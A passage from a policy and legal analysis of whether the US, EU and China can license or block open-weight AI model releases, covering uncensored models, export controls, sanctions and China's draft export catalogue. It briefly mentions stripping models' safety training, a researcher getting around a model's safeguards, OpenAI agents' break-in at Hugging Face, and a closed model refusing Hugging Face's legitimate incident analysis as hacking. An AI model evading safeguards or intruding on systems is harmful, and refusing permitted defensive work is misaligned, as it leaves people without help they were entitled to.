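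The number of potential targets has grown quickly. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*, extracted 760,460 models from Hugging Face. Bin Adil and Aamir put the hub's total at 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026, almost four times as many. These are counts of files and folders, and one person may have hundreds.

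Duan and colleagues attribute 50% of the recorded links between models to fine-tunes, 33% to adapters, 10% to quantized versions and 4% to merges. An authority that wanted to approve every derivative would therefore mostly be reviewing small, inexpensive changes by people who have never had to deal with a regulator. Many of them leave few records. Stalnaker and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that less popular models are more likely to have incomplete documentation.

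Only a small share of uploads openly offer a model without its safety training. Bahrad Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified about 8,600 repositories of such models, less than half of 1% of the models that Laufer and colleagues mapped that year. The true number is probably higher, because some uploaders do not advertise the change. Sokhansanj also found that a small group of uploaders accounted for most of the downloads. An authority could affect much of the supply by bringing a few dozen cases against this group, as long as it could identify the people behind the accounts.

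A legislature could forbid anyone to publish a model with its safeguards removed. The rule would apply regardless of compute, so it would close the gap left by the thresholds. But fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident when the new training examples include no refusals. The ban would have to either exempt people who did not know they had weakened the safeguards or require every hobbyist to run safety tests before publishing a model. It would also apply to security researchers who remove safeguards to study them.

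### Finding an anonymous uploader

An investigator would start with the hub. Opening an account usually takes little more than an email address, but the hub also records the internet addresses from which the user logged in. With a subpoena or court order, the authority could obtain these records, then ask the internet provider which customer was using the address at the time. US courts often require some evidence of wrongdoing before they let anyone unmask an anonymous speaker. The authority may be unable to identify the uploader if the provider has deleted its logs, or if the uploader used a throwaway email address and a service that hides internet addresses.

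Investigators may also be able to trace an uploader through a user name that appears on a programming site or chat server, or through the payment company that handles donations and knows who receives them. Many uploaders make no attempt to hide. In 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford published chat models that he had retrained on data without refusals, under his own name and with an essay explaining the method. He had no legal reason to conceal his work. Under a ban, some of these people would stop and others would take more care to stay anonymous, so the ease of identifying them today is a poor guide to what would happen.

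Even after identifying an uploader, the authority needs an effective penalty. Few individuals could pay the daily fines in the Senate bill, so those fines would deter them little more than a single $300,000 fine would. Criminal charges would be a stronger threat, but prosecutors would have to show that the uploader knew the model was covered, which is difficult when so many models are published without a record of the models they were built from. An uploader abroad might be beyond the reach of either penalty.

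A licence is easiest to enforce against people who want an audience. A publisher whose models attract thousands of downloads generally needs a stable account and a reputation. Investigators can use both to trace the publisher, who risks losing them by breaking the rules. Someone who only wants to release one dangerous file needs neither. They can open an account, upload the file and never log in again, and other people will have copied it by the time investigators obtain an email address by subpoena.

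## Could a government bind a foreign laboratory?

A foreign laboratory is usually much easier to identify than an anonymous uploader. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi K3, has an office, investors and paying customers. But American and European officials cannot search that office. A government may pass laws about conduct abroad that affects people at home, but it needs the other country's consent to enforce them there, and courts generally refuse to collect another state's regulatory fines. An American or European rule therefore binds Moonshot only to the extent that the company wants something the Americans or Europeans control, such as access to customers, chips or banks.

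### Eleven days in July

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models. Moonshot presumably held every copy of the weights during those eleven days, so an order to stop the release would have worked if the company had obeyed it.

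On July 22, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used them in Thailand, according to *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering a trade blacklist and sanctions. Moonshot published K3's weights five days later. It denies the distillation, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security, thinks Fable probably had no impact on K3, given the dates.

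No American law required Moonshot to ask permission, and the two bills before Congress might not have covered K3, the model that alarmed Washington. Both bills set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights at a time, so the formula for training compute gives about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens of training data, and K3 would pass the threshold only after about 160 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion. K3 therefore falls below the threshold unless it needed about ten times as much text, or very heavy computation in the later stages of training.

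### The Entity List

The trade blacklist Bessent mentioned is the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps. Anyone who wants to send American goods, software or technology to a listed company needs a government licence, which the department usually refuses.

Accounts conflict on what a listing would do to K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes it as effectively cutting off US access to the listed laboratories, and Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes it as restricting Moonshot's imports. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes it as restricting exports to the listed company. This last reading is better because the list governs what Americans send to a company, not what they receive from it. The Just Security essay against a ban calls it a "puzzling idea" to use export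 controls to limit what American companies can buy.

The US Commerce Department put the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025, but Zhipu kept publishing weights. In July 2026, Hugging Face needed help analysing the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A closed American model refused because its guardrails classified the request as a hacking attempt, so Hugging Face ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines instead. The listing had not stopped an American company from openly using the laboratory's model.

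Adding Moonshot to the Entity List could make its next model more expensive. Listed companies generally cannot obtain advanced American technology, as Singh explains in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, and suppliers often avoid them altogether. A listing would have little effect on Moonshot's access to the most advanced chips, since the United States already bans their sale to China. If Moonshot did use such chips in Thailand, it got around a stricter rule than the Entity List. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that Commerce opened a formal investigation into whether Chinese laboratories had obtained restricted chips, but that an administration official described the talks about listing Moonshot as preliminary.

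### Sanctions and "informational materials"

Sanctions would hurt Moonshot more. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, freeze property in which a foreign person has an interest and forbid transactions involving it. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, Americans could no longer pay for its online service or invest in it. Singh reports that the company was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, after a final funding round at a reported valuation of about $50 billion. Many foreign banks would also drop Moonshot, because they depend on access to dollars.

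Sanctions would affect large hosts as well. K3's copyright licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. An American company could not lawfully sign that agreement if Moonshot were sanctioned. Someone who only downloads the file does not pay Moonshot or negotiate with it. To apply sanctions to that person, the government would have to argue that Moonshot keeps a property interest in each copy through its licence terms, which is doubtful if copyright does not protect weights.

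Even if a download did count as a transaction, an IEEPA exemption might protect it. Congress added the exemption in 1988, in the Berman Amendment, to keep embargoes from blocking books and ideas, and widened it in 1994. It bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format or medium. Great Lakes Customs Law's *Trump Tariff Exemption* quotes the statute's examples, which include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds.

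The exemption has already helped defeat a ban on downloads. In 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, and the Commerce Department prepared to remove it from American app stores. A federal court in Washington blocked the removal before it took effect. *TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security Based Restrictions* (2023) recounts that the court found the order exceeded the president's powers, partly because the content on TikTok was informational material. The case helps K3's users but does not settle their position, because the court was protecting the videos people exchanged through the app, and a language model's weights are more like the app than the videos.

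It is unclear whether the exemption covers weights, because two sets of federal regulations define "informational materials" differently. The Justice Department's rules on sales of sensitive data, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information or informational materials*, limit the term to expressive material and exclude data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". Weights would probably fail that test, since people download them to run them and nobody can read them. An older Treasury sanctions rule, reproduced by FindLaw, implements the Trading with the Enemy Act, a different statute with the same exemption. Its list repeats the same examples and adds "other information and informational articles", without that limit. A court would not have to follow either agency, because since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges decide for themselves what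 an unclear statute means.

The downloader's best argument is the statute's breadth. Congress listed CD-ROMs, which often carried software in 1994, and made the format irrelevant. The government's best argument comes from Henderson and Lemley's case against copyright in weights. If no human wrote the numbers, they are hard to describe as expression. I expect a court would hesitate to extend a protection written for books and films to a 1.4-terabyte file of numbers, but the text could be read to allow it.

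Two limits on the exemption are clearer. It does not cover material that is incomplete when the parties make their deal, as the Justice Department's rules expressly state. K3's weights were complete on July 27, but a contract for technical support or for an early copy of the next model would not be exempt. The exemption also does not cover items under export controls meant to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. Commerce could try to use this limit by putting model weights on its control list. The Biden administration created a category for them in its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The same essay reports that a company suing over the Fable order has argued that Fable is informational material, so a court may address the question in a case about a closed American model.

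### Commerce's power over foreign technology

The Entity List restricts exports, but the Commerce Department's programme for information and communications technology and services (ICTS) was designed for imports. Under the programme, which grew out of a 2019 executive order, the department can prohibit transactions in technology from companies subject to a foreign adversary's control. The order's list of transactions includes installation and use. Just Security's case for testing Chinese models identifies the programme as an authority that could bar American firms from hosting them or sending traffic to servers in China, and cites two precedents.

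In June 2024 Commerce banned the antivirus software of the Russian company Kaspersky. It reasoned that Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services and that antivirus software has privileged access to a user's computer. A similar order could name Moonshot, but it would have less effect on models already downloaded. Commerce also stopped Kaspersky from sending updates, which affected copies already installed because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A copy of K3 downloaded in July needs no updates and will give the same answers in five years, with no connection to Moonshot.

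The second precedent, a January 2025 rule on connected vehicles, banned a whole category of Chinese and Russian technology in cars. Cars come through ports and dealers, where officials can check them. To write a similar rule for models, Commerce would first have to define what counts as a Chinese model. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of the Chinese model Kimi, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. A rule that left out such derivatives would be easy to avoid, but including them would extend the rule to American products whose customers may not know where the underlying model came from.

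The ICTS order also rests on IEEPA, so if Commerce ordered a company to stop using K3, the company could invoke IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. The programme would work best against hosts and other businesses, because inspectors could examine their contracts and servers.

A government can test K3 without Moonshot's help. American and British government institutes assessed the model jointly and published their results within days. A Just Security article arguing for regulation over a ban proposes making access to the American market conditional on such tests, for both domestic and foreign models. Officials could then review an open-weight model even if its developer never applied. They could do so only once the weights were public, so refusing market access could limit commercial use but not publication.

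The same essay suggests that a company complaining of stolen technology should go to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block imports of infringing products. That route would probably fail for downloads, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers physical things, not digital files.

### Senator Hawley's bill

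Congress could avoid the limits of IEEPA by passing a new statute, since the exemption restricts only the president. On January 29, 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would prohibit "the importation into the United States" of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment.

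TechInformed reported that the bill would stop Americans from downloading models such as R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, mentions a ban on imports from China, but neither it nor the bill mentions downloading.

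The bill's definitions support TechInformed's reading. They count software as technology and trade secrets as intellectual property. Trade secrets are rarely physical goods, so a ban on importing them makes little sense unless "importation" includes electronic transfer. However, the word usually refers to bringing in goods, the bill never defines it, and courts tend to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Applying the ban to downloads is also difficult in practice. If Moonshot uploads K3 to a server in Virginia and a student in Ohio downloads it from there, the importer would seem to be Moonshot or the hub, because the file crossed the border before the download.

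TechInformed's list of penalties also combines penalties from two parts of the bill. A wilful breach of the import ban would carry the export control statute's criminal penalties, including the 20 years in prison. The $100 million fine is for breaching a separate ban on joint research with Chinese organisations and on transferring research information to or from them. A company that downloaded K3 would face that fine only if a court treated the weights as research information. A company that breached the import ban by accident could still owe a civil penalty.

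The bill does not prohibit possessing or using a model, so anyone who wanted a Chinese model could lawfully download it during the 180 days before the ban began and keep it afterwards. AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, listed the bill as proposed in April 2025. Like the other bills of this Congress, it lapses in January 2027. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing.

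### What Washington did

Officials had already considered most of the ideas they discussed after K3. According to Axios, the administration considered four measures in 2025: Entity List designations for several Chinese laboratories, an official warning about them, an order making American hosts liable for security breaches, and supply-chain rules from Commerce. Officials who wanted to avoid new regulation blocked all four. K3's release revived them, partly because some of those officials had left.

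The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that senior officials spent weeks debating sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers. Then 179 AI companies signed a letter against restricting open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a blanket ban on open weights but favoured measures against distillation by Chinese companies. The administration dropped the restrictions for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

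In August the White House finalized its voluntary review framework, which explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A policy consultant told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3", because it depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill.

The late-2026 Reuters report in Hindustan Times states that officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action against Chinese AI companies" and were instead considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November two Republican House committee chairmen recommended banning such models from federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Their recommendations have no legal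 force.

The government's strongest step was a Commerce rule on remote access to advanced American chips, issued on November 16 and effective immediately. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must identify their end users, and sales of chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil need additional licences, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). If the rule works, it may slow the training of Moonshot's future models. It does not restrict K3 or the successor whose weights Moonshot published that month.

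The US government's restraint is weak evidence of what the law allows, because no court has had to decide the question. Officials held back after pressure from American industry and during a trade truce with China that President Trump wanted to keep. A government less worried about either could sanction Moonshot in a day, but the published model file would stay online.

### The European Union's reach

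The EU's AI Act already applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Anyone in the EU can download Moonshot's K3 from a public hub, so Moonshot is very likely a provider under the Act.

K3's copyright licence requires large hosts to reach a separate agreement, which appears to put the model outside the EU's exemption for open models. Moonshot would therefore have to meet the full documentation requirements. It may also face the heavier requirements for models with systemic risk, because K3 would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP if it was trained on about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for K2.

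A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing such a model on the market. The representative, a person or company with a written mandate from the provider, checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Commission why. Regulators thus have a contact in the EU who can hand over documents. But only the provider can be fined for breaching these duties, so a representative in Dublin would not have to pay Moonshot's fines.

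Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. K3 came out too late to get extra time to comply, but models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027.

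The AI Act's closest equivalent to refusing a licence is the power to recall a model. But Moonshot could comply only by deleting its own page on a hub, and other people's copies would stay online. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares rules on open-weight models in the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, concludes that current frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) also finds significant gaps in the Act and its accompanying code of practice.

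It is unclear whether Moonshot has appointed a representative or notified the Commission about K3. The first list of signatories to the code of practice, in August 2025, included no Chinese laboratory. It is also unclear whether the more than 30 companies that received the Commission's August requests over missing training-data summaries include any foreign open-weight developers. A fine takes longer, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Commission does not seem to have fined any foreign open-weight developer by December 2026.

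A European fine against a foreign company may go unpaid. Clearview AI, an American firm, built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €90 million between 2022 and 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and argued that European law did not apply to it. As far as is publicly known, it has not paid. Moonshot might behave differently if it wanted European customers for its paid service, since the Commission could then threaten those sales.

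A laboratory can also formally withdraw from a market through its licence terms. Tencent, another Chinese company, has released open-weight models under a licence that excludes users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. This moves the obligation to a company that European authorities can reach. The rule does not cover a hobbyist in Lyon who ignores the licence and downloads the model, because they are not putting a product on the EU market.

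### DeepSeek in Italy

Italy has acted against a Chinese developer whose weights were public. In January 2025 its data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data their chatbot collected and where they stored it. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30 the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

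The weights of R1, which DeepSeek had released ten days earlier under the MIT licence, stayed on Hugging Face. Italians could still download them or use a copy hosted by a company outside China. This was a reasonable result for the Garante, because someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends no personal data to DeepSeek. The same order would have achieved very little for an authority worried about the model's capabilities.

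## Can a laboratory's own government license its releases?

A laboratory's own government is best placed to control what it publishes, because it can enter the laboratory's offices, question its staff and punish it at home. DeepSeek could tell the Italian authorities that their law did not apply to it, but it could not tell the Chinese government the same. The United States and China already run licensing systems that could control releases. Their export controls require companies to get a state licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Publishing weights on an open website sends them to every country at once, so a licence to export a model's weights could also work as a licence to publish them.

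### The exclusion for published technology

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover files as well as physical goods, and even some transfers that never cross a border. If an American company lets a foreign engineer in California see controlled technology, the regulations count this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a deemed export.

The regulations do not cover technology or software that is already public. Under this published-information exclusion, material counts as published if the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, as with a file on a website open to everyone. An open-weight model under the MIT licence easily qualifies, but a model whose developer gives the weights only to approved applicants, as Meta first did with LLaMA, probably does not. The exclusion keeps export law from restricting journals, libraries and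 open research, and it means officials need not try to stop foreigners from seeing what anyone can download.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly limited exports of AI chips, but it also created the first American control on model weights. This control, entry 4E091 on the Commerce Department's control list, covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* described a December 2024 draft that sorted countries into three groups. Britain, most other European countries and Japan faced no strict limits, while China and Russia could not receive the most advanced weights. The draft justified the threshold by the danger that the next generation of models would help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

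The rule exempted published weights, however much computation had gone into training them. The Commerce Department said that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. The exemption made little practical difference, because the largest open models of the day were below the threshold anyway. Oddly, though, an American laboratory would have needed a licence to sell a copy of a very large model to one bank in Brazil, but not to post the same file where the Chinese army could download it.

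In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes 4E091 as rescinded, while Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes only a policy of not enforcing it. On either account, no American laboratory has had to apply for a licence under the rule.

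Commerce could narrow the exclusion by regulation, as it has for some encryption software and for computer files that machines can use to make guns. Both can remain controlled even after someone posts them online. Commerce has made no such exception for model weights. If it did, opponents would challenge the licence as a restraint on speech.

### The order to Anthropic

Commerce went further in June 2026 without writing a general rule. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was open to ordinary customers and had safeguards against uses such as hacking, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a smaller group. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher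 at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it.

On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes this wording from a copy seen by Bloomberg. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the controls were necessary. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone.

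Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the case for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The method in question, as Anthropic understood it, was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

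That is one party's account, and the government did not publish its own. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* a report that officials also worried that a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos might distil it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

On June 26, Lutnick relaxed the order to let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable remained unavailable. The same day, another developer announced that it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that Commerce removed the requirement for both models on June 30, eighteen days after the letter. Anthropic then restored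 access without having heard the reason for the order, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

The legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow without one. Lutnick relied on a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter covered all foreigners.

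They also doubt that using a model over the internet is an export at all. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that customers who use software remotely, without receiving the technology or its source code, are not receiving an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The suit may have become moot when Commerce lifted the requirement, in which case no court will settle the question.

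### Why the same order would fail on a published model

The order worked because customers could reach the models only through Anthropic's service. The company could end every use of Fable, lawful or not, by refusing requests, and it did so within hours. It could also restore access. If the order was a mistake, customers lost eighteen days of service.

On June 13, the day after the letter, Z.ai published the weights of GLM 5.2 under the MIT licence. Commerce could not take comparable action against that release, because Z.ai is a Chinese company that was already on the Entity List and its model was not an American export. A letter to Hugging Face, an American company, would have faced the published-information exclusion, and Hugging Face could have deleted only its own copy anyway.

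The same obstacle applies to developers outside China. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights a few days before the letter arrived, the regulations would no longer have covered them, because the weights would have been public. Neither the order nor its lifting eighteen days later would have affected the copies people had already downloaded.

Hoefer observes that export law developed around the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another and fits a continuously available service awkwardly. A weights file is such an item, so the regulations suit open weights until publication, when the exclusion puts the file outside their scope. For a hosted model, by contrast, Commerce's authority is doubtful but its order is easy to carry out.

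A letter like Anthropic's, if it arrived before publication, would probably stop an American open release for as long as it stayed in force, even if a court later found the letter unlawful. The laboratory could argue that posting the weights makes them public and therefore needs no licence, but few companies would risk prosecution to test that argument.

However, Commerce would have to learn of the model in time and write to each developer separately. The White House's voluntary review might have given Commerce that warning, but it reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, and this is persuasive for the laboratory's own servers and for the days before an upload.

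### China's draft catalogue

China controls technology exports through a catalogue that its Ministry of Commerce has maintained since 2001. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the version in force since July 2025. Companies may not export technologies in the first part of the catalogue and need a licence to export those in the second. Beijing has used the catalogue in disputes over software before. In 2020 it added certain algorithms after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

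On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the country's technology export catalogue, 23 of them for AI technologies. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would prohibit the export of 6 of the AI technologies and require a licence to export the other 17.

The entry that matters most for open-weight models covers the "core technology" of large models. This includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), the underlying source code, the design of the model, and methods for training it or running it faster. The entry applies if a model meets any one of three conditions:

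- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, which is another word for weights;
- it is at a "global leading" level, which a note explains as ranking in the world's top ten.

The compute condition had no practical effect in October. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the Chinese models with the most training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The parameter condition covers more models. Large Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters at a time, so they take less compute to train than their size suggests. Kimi K3 is probably below the compute threshold, but with 2.8 trillion parameters it is well above the parameter threshold.

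ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai had none that large, but all three had models near or above one trillion. Alibaba has announced plans for models of five to ten trillion. A developer could avoid the condition by building a slightly smaller model or by splitting a large one in two.

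The ranking condition is the vaguest. The draft does not name a ranking organisation, and the rankings may concern overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. A small, cheap model that many people use could therefore be covered. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which ranked first by usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Developers cannot know in advance how a new model will rank, so they could learn that the condition applied only after publishing the model.

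### Important data and the three conditions

The draft has another entry for models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Reports differ on how this entry relates to the three conditions. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, describes the restriction as covering models trained on important data that also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the data condition and the thresholds separately.

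If the draft required a licence only when all its conditions were met, Moonshot could publish a successor to K3 without one by keeping important data out of the training set. The draft would then cover few open releases, because most laboratories train mainly on public text.

The separate reading is correct. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, which reviewed each entry in the announcement's annex, treats the data entry and the core-technology entry as independent, and the compute, size and ranking conditions as alternatives. The data entry has its own exceptions, such as when important data makes up at most 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several other requirements. The firm states that the core-technology entry may still cover a model that qualifies for such an exception. The exceptions would make little sense if the two entries were one. ChinaTalk and Colville also read the three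 conditions as alternatives.

Models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, would be in the prohibited part of the catalogue. A laboratory could not lawfully publish the weights of such a model at all, even if the data never left China.

### Registration and automatic licences

The new entries were only proposals, and the ministries took comments until November 15. But from October 16 until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must register first. Registration applies when an exporter transfers ownership abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or passes control of the technology's owner to a foreigner, and the ministry may add other cases. It also covers exports already under way. Exporters decide for themselves whether they need to register and, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), must declare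 the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and price.

Some of these questions suit a sale better than a free download, which has no price and no single recipient. However, the law firm cites granting permission to use model weights as an example of licensing technology abroad, and the MIT licence grants that permission to everyone. The form also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

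The ministry set out its plans for open releases in a Q&A, reprinted in full in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Developers who make restricted AI technology open-source would get automatic licences and could export almost as soon as they filed. The catalogue would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, access to a model through an online service, or small versions that run on a customer's device. A company that installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would need a licence.

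The two governments have thus drawn the line in different places.

| | US rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | US order of June 2026 (lifted) | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models meeting any one of three conditions, or trained on important data |
| Sending weights to a foreign customer | Licence, with exceptions for close allies | Licence | Licence |
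| Publishing weights for the first time | No licence | Licence on the letter's wording, but the exclusion might defeat it | Automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Use through an online service | Not covered | Licence | Not covered |

Even if it granted licences automatically, the ministry would know in advance who was releasing what. There is not yet a procedure for licensing technology automatically. Colville compares such licences with China's automatic licences for imported goods, which usually take ten working days. If Moonshot had applied on the day it announced K3, a ten-working-day wait would have delayed the weights by about three days.

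He thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor releases, since open-source AI is central to the leadership's strategy. But if that strategy changed, the ministries would already have a way to delay or block the strongest models. To do the same today, the American government would have to write another letter or pass a new rule.

### What Chinese laboratories did next

Chinese developers kept publishing while the consultation was open. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, software that runs models more efficiently. It may count as core technology, even though it is not a model, because it speeds up a highly ranked one. On October 22 a social-media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax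 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. If that is accurate, registration took less than a week. But the report does not identify the releases, and a state outlet had reason to reassure the industry.

ChinaTalk saw an incentive to publish before the catalogue becomes final, because anything published by then stays outside it. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. If it is about as large as K3, Moonshot had to register it, but nothing public shows whether it did.

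China Telecom, a state-owned operator, published a smaller model later that month. Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion at a time, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). That is far below two trillion parameters, and by the usual formula its training would have needed about 980 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Unless the model reaches a top-ten ranking or contains sensitive data, China Telecom could have published it without a licence even if the draft had been in force. The company trained it on 8,192 Huawei chips, so American limits on chip exports did not prevent the release either.

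It is unclear whether the ministries had issued the final catalogue by December. If they had not, registration was still the only new duty in force, and no Chinese laboratory had yet needed one of the automatic licences.

### Refusing a release and recalling one

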